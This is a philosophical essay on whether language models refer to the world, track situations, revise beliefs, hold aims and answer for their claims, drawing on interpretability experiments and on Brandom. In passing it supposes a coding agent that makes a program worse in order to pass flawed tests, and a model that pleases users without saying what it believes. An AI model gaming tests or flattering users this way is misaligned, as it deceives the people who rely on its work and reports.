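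The first two positions disagree over whether skill in inference counts as a kind of meaning or only as elaborate syntax. Søgaard suspects that the difference is largely verbal. A model that infers that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle must have some record of how cars and vehicles are related. One could deny that the model has inferential semantics only by claiming that it has memorised all its inferences, and language models are too small to do that.

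The second and third positions differ on whether structure can supply reference. Søgaard's main evidence is that researchers can match English words with German ones without a dictionary. They take the lists of numbers that represent English words in one model and German words in another, and rotate one set until its pattern of distances fits the other's. "Dog" then lands near "Hund". Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only inferential semantics.

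That doesn't follow. English and German speakers talk about much the same world, so their words will be related in similar ways. Someone could match the stations on two underground maps in scripts she couldn't read by comparing where the lines cross, and still have no idea which city they showed. Søgaard partly allows for this, saying that the evidence supports only *weak* referential semantics, which connects a model's representations with other representations, such as those of images, and not *strong* referential semantics, which connects them with the world itself.

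Søgaard objects to the fifth position by imagining a model that already answers so well that training on human feedback leaves its weights unchanged. Butlin would have to say that the model refers to things after this training but not before. If people download copies of both versions, some copies will refer and others won't, although all of them are identical. Søgaard finds this absurd. An externalist needn't agree, because identical things often differ in status because of their history, as a real banknote and a perfect forgery do. It would be much stranger, though, to say that one copy *understands* English and the other doesn't.

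A similar distinction, between understanding a word and referring with it, weakens his objection to the fourth position. Suppose two models learn from the same text that "door" completes "Benny slams the ____". One relies on a connection between slamming and doors, the other on a connection between Benny and doors. Externalists have no reason to say that the first understands the sentence better, since both models have the same links with the people who wrote the text. But people can refer to things with words they understand poorly. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and he still referred to elms when he said "elm". So externalists can say that both models' words refer to doors, and use a theory of inferential role to decide which model understands them.

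Søgaard settles on a sixth position, that internal structure and external history both help connect words to the world. He thinks structure matters more for colour words and history more for proper names.

### What researchers have found inside networks

Experiments can partly answer whether a model's internal structure mirrors anything. Researchers often use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact, but the model may not be using it. To find out, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

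The best-known early experiment used Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves. According to Millière and Buckner, probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When researchers altered the activations as if a disc had been flipped, the network produced moves that would have been legal on the altered board. The patchwork of rules that Beckmann and Queloz describe therefore produces a record of the board that the network uses.

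*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes several other early studies of models trained on ordinary text. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave BERT and two similar models prompts containing words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". The more alike two colours look to people, the more alike the activations for their names tended to be, though the match was modest. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia that corresponded to where landmarks are and when events happened.

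In a third study, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that when a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about the capital of Poland, it had added a particular list of numbers to its activations. When they added the same list in a different prompt, where the model was about to say "China", it could say "Beijing" instead. The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

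A dispute over models trained on Manhattan taxi routes shows why it helps to look inside them. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on sequences giving a taxi's starting point, destination and turns. The most accurate model made legal turns 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that its routes implied, they found many impossible streets and concluded that the model was very far from having learned the city's map.

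In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of that network, which had learned from random walks. For each of about 4,500 intersections, they averaged the activations to get a direction representing the taxi's presence there. On new routes, the directions for 99.6 per cent of the intersections revealed the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time.

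They then edited the activations to simulate moving the taxi. Suppose it is just west of its destination, so the right move is east. The researchers subtracted the direction for that intersection and added the direction for one just south of the destination. If the network was using the directions, it should now choose north. For 94 per cent of the intersections they tested, such edits worked more than half the time.

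The impossible streets had a different explanation. On long journeys of a kind rare in training, the signal for the true intersection sometimes faded until the signal for another was stronger, and the network made a turn that would have been legal at that other intersection. About a quarter of the illegal moves involved this mistake. Removing the wrong signal cut the probability of an illegal move by just over half. So the network had learned the map well but sometimes lost track of its position. What a network learned also depended on the routes used to train it. In a network of the same size trained on slightly varied shortest routes, the researchers could reliably read the taxi's position at only 17 per cent of intersections.

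These sequences of turns are much simpler than English, and Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that richer settings may require further abilities. Two other studies from 2026 used language models. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested them on orientation problems and sequences of spatial instructions. When researchers replaced activations in the middle layers with those for a different spatial situation, the answers shifted towards that situation. Removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 29 per cent on orientation and by 14.5 per cent on the instructions, while removing unrelated features had almost no effect.

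*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) describes probes that use a model's activations to recover relations described in a text, such as how objects are arranged. The researchers trained the probes for spatial layout on controlled sentences, but the probes also worked on more natural sentences in English, French, Italian and Spanish. Pushing the activations one way along the probe's direction made the correct word more likely, and the other way made it less likely.

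These experiments are good evidence that language models track the situations that sentences describe, and not only which words occur near each other. But a model can track that a cup is to the left of a plate even when the cup and plate exist only in the experimenter's example, so tracking situations isn't yet evidence that the model refers to anything.

### Why a map may not settle what it is a map of

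Correspondences are easy to find. The distances between some patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not be representing asteroids. Williams therefore also requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the internal structure, and that its success at its tasks depend on how well that structure matches what it supposedly represents.

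Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar test. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly with respect to that thing, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The taxi network seems to meet these conditions, at least on the sort of journeys it was trained on. But Yetman doesn't say whether language models represent the world or just features of text, and evidence of this kind often fits both answers. People use "navy" and "turquoise" in similar sentences because the colours are similar, so a model that had learned only the patterns in the sentences would also mirror the similarity between the colours.

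Williams separates the two answers with an example. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it for a while, and a language model continues to answer "Warsaw". The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw". What the model represents may depend on which task it has, and we can't determine that from its activations.

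One way to decide whether a system's words are connected to the world is to look at why it came to behave as it does. Frogs snap at small black things because those things have usually been flies, and flies are food. So when a frog catches a pellet instead, it has made a mistake. The corresponding history for a language model is its training. The first stage strengthens answers that match the text, whether or not the text is true. On this account, it is hard to say that a model with no further training represents Warsaw rather than the use of the word "Warsaw".

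A map also doesn't determine its own orientation. On a planet that was an exact mirror image of ours, people would call one hand "right" and most would write with it, but it would be the hand we call left. Apart from some reports of experiments in particle physics, where nature distinguishes left from right, their books would contain the same words as ours in the same order. A model trained on them would have the same weights as one trained here and would contain the same map of Manhattan. Yet if the two models' words refer to directions at all, "right" refers to opposite directions, and nothing in either model could account for the difference.

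This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain reference by internal structure alone, but it gives no special reason to doubt that machines can refer. The people on the two planets would have mirror-image brains, organised in exactly the same way, and they too would mean different things by "right", because they have been holding up different hands when they say the word. The two models differ in an analogous way, because the people who wrote their training text held up different hands. A critic who thinks this connection is too indirect needs to explain why an indirect connection is enough for us to refer to Peano, whom nobody now alive has met.

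### Pictures, tools and feedback

Many current models take in images as well as text. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) applies activation editing to models processing photographs. Researchers changed the activations that carried an object's position and asked the models whether the object was on the left or the right. The edit reversed the answer in a median of 64.6 per cent of cases across the models tested. Control edits also reversed some answers, but clearly fewer. So these models use information about where things are in a picture, not just the words people usually put in captions.

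Photographs do not, however, solve the problem of the mirror-image planet. If the cameras there are mirror images of ours, they will produce files with the same numbers in the same order. Searle was right that, to a computer, pictures are more input of the same general kind as text. But pictures connect the model to things without relying on anyone's description of them. From a photograph of the bakery with its blinds down, a model could learn that the bakery was shut that day even if nobody had mentioned it.

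Training a model on images as well as text does concede Bender and Koller's objection, as critics sometimes say, but their objection was only to systems trained on form alone. If they are right, engineers have a reason to add cameras, but it doesn't follow that machines can't learn what words mean. An externalist thinks the concession was unnecessary. Pictures also help with some words much more than others. A photograph of a tomato is useful for "red", but for "justice" or "Napoleon" a model, like most people, has to rely mainly on what others say.

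Millière and Buckner report an argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière that representing the world depends on a history that selects internal states because they carry information about the world. On this view, neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient. Training on human preferences could provide such a history, since people tend to prefer accurate answers and the training strengthens whatever in the model produces them.

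The move to Kraków reveals a limit to this argument. If the people who rank the answers haven't heard about the move, they will keep rewarding "Warsaw". They reward answers they believe, which are true only to the extent that the rankers know or check the facts. But schoolteachers also mark answers by what they believe, and their pupils still manage to refer to Warsaw. So if this limit ruled out reference for chatbots, it would rule it out for the pupils too.

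Tools can correct a model's mistake even when everyone shares it. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to work out what to do. When someone tells it that he has spilled his drink, it finds a sponge and takes it to the spill. If the sponge isn't where everyone thinks it is, the robot will come back without it. Using tools doesn't by itself change a model's weights, but developers can train the model on the results, strengthening whatever led to a clean table. Its success would then depend on sponges rather than on sentences about them. The robot would also use the word "sponge" in response to sponges and pick one up when asked, which are the two parts of the word's role that text leaves out.

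## From using language to rational agency

If a network's words connect with the world and it knows, more or less, what follows from what, it would be a competent speaker. To be a rational agent, it would also have to revise its beliefs correctly when it learns something new and have aims stable enough to guide what it does. On Brandom's view, a rational agent is also answerable for what it says, so other people can ask for its reasons and expect it to take a claim back if it has none.

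A system could meet one of these requirements for rational agency and fail the others. A program that recalculates a railway timetable whenever the operator cancels a train revises its plans correctly but has no aims. A dog digging for its bone has an aim, but we don't expect it to defend a claim. A person may be answerable for what they say and still be bad at working out what it implies.

### Ignoring what doesn't matter

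In the argument from belief updating, Brandom doubted that any algorithm could produce the ability to tell which information bears on which inference. Word problems in arithmetic test a small part of this ability. Suppose a baker makes 40 loaves on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday, and ten of Sunday's loaves are smaller than usual. She makes 120 loaves in total, because the smaller ones still count. Someone who assumes that every number in the problem must be used will subtract the ten and answer 110.

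*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added clauses of this kind to questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems. It tested about 25 models, mostly small ones that anyone can download, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. A single irrelevant clause reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent. The models still struggled when the prompt contained several solved versions of the same question, or examples with similar distractions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data, in which word problems seldom contain irrelevant information.

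A later study weakens the case for that conclusion. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also found that accuracy fell when they changed the names and numbers in the problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant effect in only eight. The altered problems tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several cases. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. But the study reassessed only the changes to names and numbers, so it doesn't challenge the result for irrelevant clauses.

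Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the cause of those failures inside Llama 3.3, a 2024 model with 70 billion weights. They argue that it solves a word problem in four stages, spread over its 80 layers. In the baker problem, it would first strip away the story, leaving a quantity *x* on one day, twice *x* on the next and a total to find. It would then plan the operations, *x* + 2*x*, substitute 40 for *x*, and compute 120.

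Probes support most of this. They could identify the people and things in the story from the early layers, but from layer 22 onwards they did little better than guessing. They could read the problem's numbers starting at layer 40, and the answer after that.

To find the planning stage, Qu and Gomes used pairs of problems that differed by one operation. They gave the model the longer problem with a worked solution that left out the extra step. Then they replaced the model's activations at the end of that solution with activations from the shorter problem. If the replacement carried the shorter problem's plan, the model should move on to the answer as if the solution were complete. The effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the full effect.

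The failures with irrelevant clauses began at this planning stage. Qu and Gomes found that a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, drew on the irrelevant clause. Some pushed the model towards the wrong plan and others pushed against it. Strengthening the opposing heads by one fixed amount corrected 51 per cent of the failures. Switching off either group on ordinary problems made accuracy collapse, so planning in general seems to depend on these heads.

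In many of its failures, then, something in the model already favoured the right plan, but too weakly. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model has no sense of what is relevant. Its failure rate is also not a guide to the failure rates of stronger models released since.

For Brandom, the important question is whether a model can treat the same fact as irrelevant to one inference and relevant to another. If someone asks how many full-sized loaves the baker made, the ten small ones matter, so the answer is 110. A model that ignored every remark about size would pass the first test but get this question wrong. Qu and Gomes also used problems with an added clause that changes the answer. A model that did well on both kinds would have a little of the ability Brandom had in mind.

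Success at word problems would count only a little against Brandom, because a word problem gives the solver everything needed in a few sentences, whereas the woman who hears about the trapdoor has to think of the fridge from everything she knows. Failure doesn't support him much either, since a tired pupil might also subtract the ten, and he asks only for abilities that are fallible and incomplete.

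### Following a change through

Once a speaker notices that a new fact matters, she has to change whatever depends on it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this in terms close to Brandom's. A speaker who claims that Paris is the capital of France takes on "epistemic obligations", such as accepting that Paris is a city in France and that France is a sovereign country. She can't deny either and stand by her claim. The paper uses this idea to introduce a measure of a model's *epistemic stability*.

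Models don't always accept consequences as simple as these. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of reasoning about what people must and may do. If visitors must sign the book, for example, then they may sign it, and someone who accepts the "must" but rejects the "may" doesn't fully understand either word. Yet even the best models often handled this kind of step inconsistently. They did particularly badly with negation and, as with people, the content of an argument affected their judgement of its logic.

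One way to change what a model will say about a fact is to correct it during a conversation. The correction becomes part of the text the model is processing, but the model's weights don't change. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton imagines a user telling a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The model apologises and agrees. We could test how far the revision extends by asking the model whether a visitor to the Sydney Opera House is in the capital. But if the user starts a new conversation, the model may say "Sydney" again.

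The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that believing something requires the ability to change one's mind in response to strong evidence against it. A trained model's weights are normally fixed, so it might seem to have no beliefs by this standard. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that models do learn within a conversation. They cite a study by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-2 improved as its prompt included more examples, much as an ideal statistical reasoner would. They suggest that the representations a model forms during a conversation could be beliefs, even if those stored in its weights are not.

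This is an awkward division, because most of our beliefs are the stored kind. The woman believes the bakery closes on Mondays even when she is asleep. Goldstein and Levinstein add that people forget things too. But a model with no memory beyond the conversation loses every correction when the conversation ends, however important. A man with severe amnesia is a closer comparison. He can follow an argument and withdraw a claim, and few of us would deny that he reasons. But if he confidently answered "Sydney" an hour after we had corrected him, we wouldn't say the correction had changed his mind about Australia's capital.

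The other way is to change the weights. This change lasts, but it may not carry over to other claims that depend on it. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Berglund and colleagues (2024) on the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on sentences like "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. So a model trained on "The bakery's new owner is Ilse Brandt" might be unable to say who Ilse Brandt is. Engineers can also edit particular weights to replace one stored fact with another, a technique called *knowledge editing*. Suppose they edited a model to say that the capital of Poland is Kraków. If the model gave the new answer but still said that the government sat in Warsaw because Warsaw was the capital, it would have learned a sentence without acquiring the belief it expresses.

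When people revise a belief, the change often lasts and spreads to related beliefs. A machine might achieve this by keeping corrections in a file and reading them at the start of each conversation, as the agents in Smallville did with their memories. A functionalist has no reason to insist that beliefs be stored in the weights. But the file would have to override the weights in every inference where the correction mattered.

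### Aims that guide action

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether language models have minds into two parts. The first is whether the models represent the world. They take five conditions from existing theories of representation and argue that models meet them all: internal states carry information about the world, affect what the model does, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Much of the evidence comes from studies like those on Othello and colour words. In one Othello experiment, researchers trained the network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it played equally well in games that began with that move.

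The second part is whether models have stable dispositions to act. A state that represents rain is a belief that it is raining only if it also combines with desires to produce action. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true.

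*Interpretationists* such as Daniel Dennett think a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. *Representationalists* such as Fodor also require internal states that play the right roles. On either view, the behaviour has to be organised enough to be explained in terms of aims.

Games provide some evidence that it is. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3, it tended to propose a more generous split if it had previously played the responder. When it ran on GPT-4, its proposals didn't change, but as the responder it asked for less if it had already been the proposer.

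Goldstein and Levinstein find newer evidence in coding agents, which break a task into smaller goals, write and test programs, and try again when a plan fails. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable for longer tasks.

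Completing such a task does not show what the agent was aiming at. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent succeeds. It may have been aiming at a working program, at passing the tests or at the programmer's approval, or it may have had no aim and just followed a routine common in its training. We can tell these possibilities apart only in cases where they lead to different actions. If one of the tests contained a mistake, an agent that wanted a working program would point it out, while one that wanted only to pass the tests might make the program worse to do so. Stalnaker's definition, like Block's requirement on realisers, concerns what a system *would* do, and we can learn little about that from one success.

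One of Goldstein and Levinstein's own reservations is that a coding agent's goals come from the user's prompt. This seems weak, because a woman whose employer sends her out for bread does want to buy bread, at least until she has bought it. Another is that agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. That is no longer true of all agents, and Leighton discusses some that can retrieve what they said in earlier sessions. In any case, an agent can have an aim that lasts only as long as the task.

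A more serious reservation is that the agent's behaviour may come from competing tendencies, some from predicting text, some from human feedback and some from the prompt. This would help explain why slight changes of wording can make models behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two possible replies.

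One reply is that each session produces a different agent with its own aims. This is reasonable for an agent that spends hours repairing a program. But if two wordings of a question get opposite answers within a minute, we would have to count two agents with opposite beliefs, and attributing beliefs would no longer help us predict anything.

The other reply is that the model has one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. Almost any answer would please someone, so to test this idea we would have to predict what the model would do when the user would be happier with a worse result. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive and recommend studying how a model's strategy in games changes with the wording of its instructions.

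### Abilities that a system works to acquire

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, consider how an agent gets its abilities as well as what it can do. They build on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who thought that intelligence consists in having a special kind of disposition. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure and does nothing to become so. Kasirzadeh and McGeer call this fragility an *object-centred disposition*. Playing the piano is an *agent-centred ability*. A person gets it by trying, hearing the result and adjusting, and loses it if she stops practising.

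Ryle also distinguished two kinds of ability that people acquire by practice. A habit, such as tying shoelaces, produces much the same movements each time. A skill, such as mountaineering, adapts to new conditions, and a skilled climber is still learning on every climb.

On this account, a classical chess program has only object-centred dispositions. Its programmers gave it rules, which it won't change even if an opponent keeps beating it with the same trick. A system trained by *reinforcement learning* starts with more or less random moves, receives rewards and penalties, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Kasirzadeh and McGeer say it works to acquire its abilities, which are therefore agent-centred.

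Kasirzadeh and McGeer call the abilities of AI systems *blended*, because they match neither human habits nor human skills. A system may perform complicated tasks very reliably in conditions like those of its training, then fail unpredictably when the conditions change slightly. Its abilities don't fade without practice, and engineers can copy them straight into another machine. People have to practise to keep their abilities, but Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest that this constant adjustment may be what makes human abilities so adaptable.

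The account explains why a fluent system might still be rigid. But it is doubtful whether the system *works* at anything. Kasirzadeh and McGeer say that when an agent practises, she intentionally does something close to what she is trying to master. A system making random moves has no intentions yet, and describing its later training as practice already assumes that it has aims. So the history of rewards can't by itself establish that the system is an agent.

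Another difficulty is that a functionalist would expect an exact copy of the trained system to have any agent-centred ability the system has, though the copy has never practised. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept the same point about a physical duplicate of a person, but reply that living creatures still need practice to *keep* their abilities. A trained network with fixed weights doesn't, so after training it resembles the glass in this respect. It could still be skilful if it adapted during a conversation or a task, as the man with amnesia might adapt to a difficult climb.

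Much of a language model's training is also unlike reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and McGeer include generating human-like text among their examples, but they cite work on GPT-2, which OpenAI trained to predict text. Their account applies better to the later stages of training, when models receive rewards for good answers or completed tasks.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer also connect skill with reasons. Ryle wrote that being intelligent is "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". A skilled climber understands, at least roughly, why a hold is unsafe. She can explain why she avoided it and learn from another climber's explanation, and in that sense she is answerable for how she climbs. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether a reinforcement-learning system could respond to reasons in this way, but think the difference is plausibly one of degree.

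### Taking back a claim

A speaker who answers for a claim must be ready to defend or withdraw it. Ana tells Ben that there is no point in going to the bakery tomorrow, because it is closed on Mondays. "How do you know?" he asks. She says there is a notice on the door. "They took it down in June," says Ben, "and I bought rolls there last Monday." Ana says, "Then I was wrong. It's probably open." She rings a neighbour she had warned that morning and tells him to ignore what she said.

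Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, describes making a claim as committing oneself. When Ana says that the bakery shuts on Mondays, she undertakes a *commitment*, and Ben may hold her to it and to what follows from it. She also needs *entitlement*, which the notice seemed to give her until Ben told her it had gone. His rolls count more strongly against her claim, because the bakery sold them last Monday, which is incompatible with its always shutting on Mondays. Ana loses her entitlement and withdraws the claim. She also has to deal with whatever depended on it, including her neighbour's plans.

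These are *normative statuses*, which depend on what people ought or are allowed to do. Ana would have been committed to the consequences of her claim even if she hadn't thought of them. If she had ignored Ben and kept saying that the bakery was shut, she would have had no right to say it, however confident she felt. Philosophers who follow Sellars use the term *space of reasons* for the network of claims, reasons and objections in which speakers have such statuses.

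Entitlement matters to listeners as well. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes what happens when someone makes a claim more strongly than her evidence allows. If a chatbot tells a reader that an exercise "cures" back pain when the only evidence is one small study, he may reason from the claim and pass on his conclusion to others, and nobody then holds the original source responsible.

Poibeau similarly argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that disputes about whether models refer to things leave this problem unsolved. A model might successfully refer to Sydney and still wrongly call it the capital of Australia.

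In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied Brandom's standard to Claude Sonnet's short answer to the question of whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He shifted the discussion to more morally loaded vocabulary, then told the model to accept an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its premises. According to Muhammad, the model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but "does not cleanly own withdrawals". He concludes that such explanations are tools within our space of reasons and that the models are not yet unambiguous participants in it. A single answer from one model can only illustrate the problem, but other researchers could repeat the test with many questions and premises.

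### Following a norm or only conforming to it

Some critics think that no improvement in such tests would be enough. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that language models only conform to regularities, whereas speakers follow norms. Brandom rejects the attempt to reduce norms to regularities, which he calls *regularism*. Someone who always spells "receive" as "recieve" is regular but wrong. If the norm were just whatever he regularly did, his spelling would be correct. Sambrotta concludes that fluent output never shows that a system is following the norms of inference, because the system could have learned only which words tend to occur together.

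On Sambrotta's account, children learn differently, because adults hold them responsible for what they say. Human feedback corrects a model's output but doesn't initiate the model into such a practice. He rejects the idea that chatbots make claims on behalf of somebody else, since it is usually unclear who that would be. He also rejects Williams and Bayne's comparison of chatbots with young children who are beginning to assert things, because he thinks a chatbot lacks even a partial grasp of inferential norms. He calls its statements *degenerate speech acts*, which have the form of assertions but lack the commitment.

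The argument against regularism is good, but it shows only that a machine's regularities can't *make* its answers correct, which is less than Sambrotta wants. A model that answers "Sydney" every time is regular, but we can call it wrong because the standard doesn't come from the model. The argument leaves open whether a model can respond to that standard. Sambrotta also claims that models learn only which words go together. This describes the first stage of training and treats it as a full account of the result, a mistake Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Experiments have to establish whether a model distinguishes good inferences from bad ones.

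*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The paper argues that when someone tells us something and we come to know it, the speaker usually speaks with "discursive respect". It holds that asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge in this way, and that present-day models can't assert anything because they are incapable of discursive respect. One could reply that models have a "quasi-respect" that works like the real thing. The paper answers that genuine respect gives the speaker a normative status, which present models lack.

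A functionalist can reply to all these critics that taking responsibility is itself a functional role. Ana took responsibility by offering her evidence, giving up the claim when the evidence failed and undoing what she had based on it. Each of these steps has typical causes and effects. The correction may also make her next claim about the bakery more careful. A machine whose states worked the same way would be taking responsibility too. Christian List and others hope to design systems that are functionally equivalent to responsible human agents, according to Kasirzadeh and McGeer, who think it is still unclear what such equivalence would involve.

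Leighton's account shows how much of the dispute is about functions. He says that models are *norm-sensitive*, because they respond to correction and repair misunderstandings. If a user who has asked about Paris explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the model changes its answer. But Leighton denies that models are *norm-responsible*, since they don't own their claims as commitments. Step-by-step reasoning would make a model responsible only if the model identified its earlier reasoning as its own, treated it as a constraint on what it does later, and defended, revised or retracted it when conflicts arose. He says that current models may argue for an action in one conversation and against it in another without any pressure to reconcile the two.

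All three of Leighton's conditions describe what a system does with its earlier claims, so they are functional. Yet he also says that what models lack is self-awareness and that better training will not supply it, because the difference between a tool and an agent is conceptual. But a conceptual difference between two states does not prevent a change from one to the other, as when a single person marries. Leighton limits his conclusion to current systems.

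Leighton could insist that ownership also requires a conscious sense of oneself as the speaker. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes roughly this view, holding that commitment and responsibility presuppose consciousness. But inferentialists needn't agree, because Brandom separates sapience from sentience. As Sambrotta notes, Simonelli (2026) defends "sapience without sentience" for language models. Anyone who makes consciousness a condition of asserting has to explain what it adds to Ana's readiness to defend and withdraw her claims.

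The role still requires much more than apologising on request. A speaker should withdraw a claim when she has lost her entitlement to it, not just because someone objects. We could test whether a model does this by telling it, after it has correctly answered "Canberra", that Australia's capital is Sydney. If it apologised as readily as when it was wrong, it would be responding to the user's displeasure rather than to reasons. Ana's call to her neighbour is harder for a chatbot to match, because a chatbot that has told a thousand people that the bakery is shut usually has no way of telling them it was mistaken.

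### Can a community make a machine answerable?

Some statuses depend on other people as well as on what someone can do. An actor who says wedding vows on stage may speak them perfectly, but he isn't married, because nobody present treats them as binding. If making a commitment is like this, a machine's abilities might never be enough for it to make one. But we might be able to make the machine answerable for what it says by treating it as answerable.

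According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), models currently "generate candidate moves" and people decide what standing those moves have. When a chatbot outputs "The bakery is shut", a user may accept the claim, question it or use it as a reason. If he repeats it, he can be responsible for doing so, but people don't normally treat the chatbot as having given its word.

We treat some things other than individual people as having made promises. A company can make a promise and later break it, although it has no mind apart from those of its members and staff. But it can answer for its promise only because it has people who can read complaints, check records and change what it does. If villagers treated a statue as an oracle and blamed it for false prophecies, it still couldn't defend or withdraw them. Our recognition may give a status to something that can already do what the status requires,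 but it doesn't give it the ability to do those things.

A community cannot take away someone's ability to give reasons by refusing to recognise it. Enslaved people could give reasons and answer for what they said as well as anyone, but courts in many countries unjustly denied them the legal status to testify. If a machine ever had the same abilities, people's unwillingness to listen to it would not show that it was only a tool.

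Recognition also has to be mutual. *Asymmetric Communication* says that keeping track of commitments requires "reciprocal assessment and accountability". Ben holds Ana to her claim, and she could equally have asked whether he was sure he bought the rolls on a Monday. To take part fully, a machine would have to remember what we have said, notice when we contradict ourselves and sometimes reject our corrections. The people who rank its answers could unintentionally train it not to do this if they preferred answers that agreed with them.

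This is also a problem for Arai and Tsugawa, who propose that truth for language models rests on a consensus that human feedback helps to establish. Agreement among the rankers can't make a claim correct, as the example of Kraków shows. If a speaker can't be right when everyone around her is wrong, she can't correct them.

Legal and moral responsibility are a separate question. Leighton says that if a model spreads harmful misinformation, the blame belongs to its developers, the companies that deploy it and its users. He may be right, but this doesn't show that the model can't answer for a claim in conversation. If a ten-year-old says that the bakery is shut, we can ask how she knows and expect her to admit it if she was guessing, even though her parents would have to pay if she broke the bakery's window.

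Kasirzadeh and McGeer ask whether it makes sense to hold a machine to account if it can't suffer for what it has done. They suggest that accountability exists partly to give agents feedback that improves their future conduct. If that is its purpose, holding a machine to account could make sense, as long as the feedback affected whatever guides its later behaviour. It would not make sense for a chatbot that forgets every conversation. Many people think that wrongdoers also ought to feel the harm they have caused, and on that view a machine without feelings could at most be answerable for its reasons.
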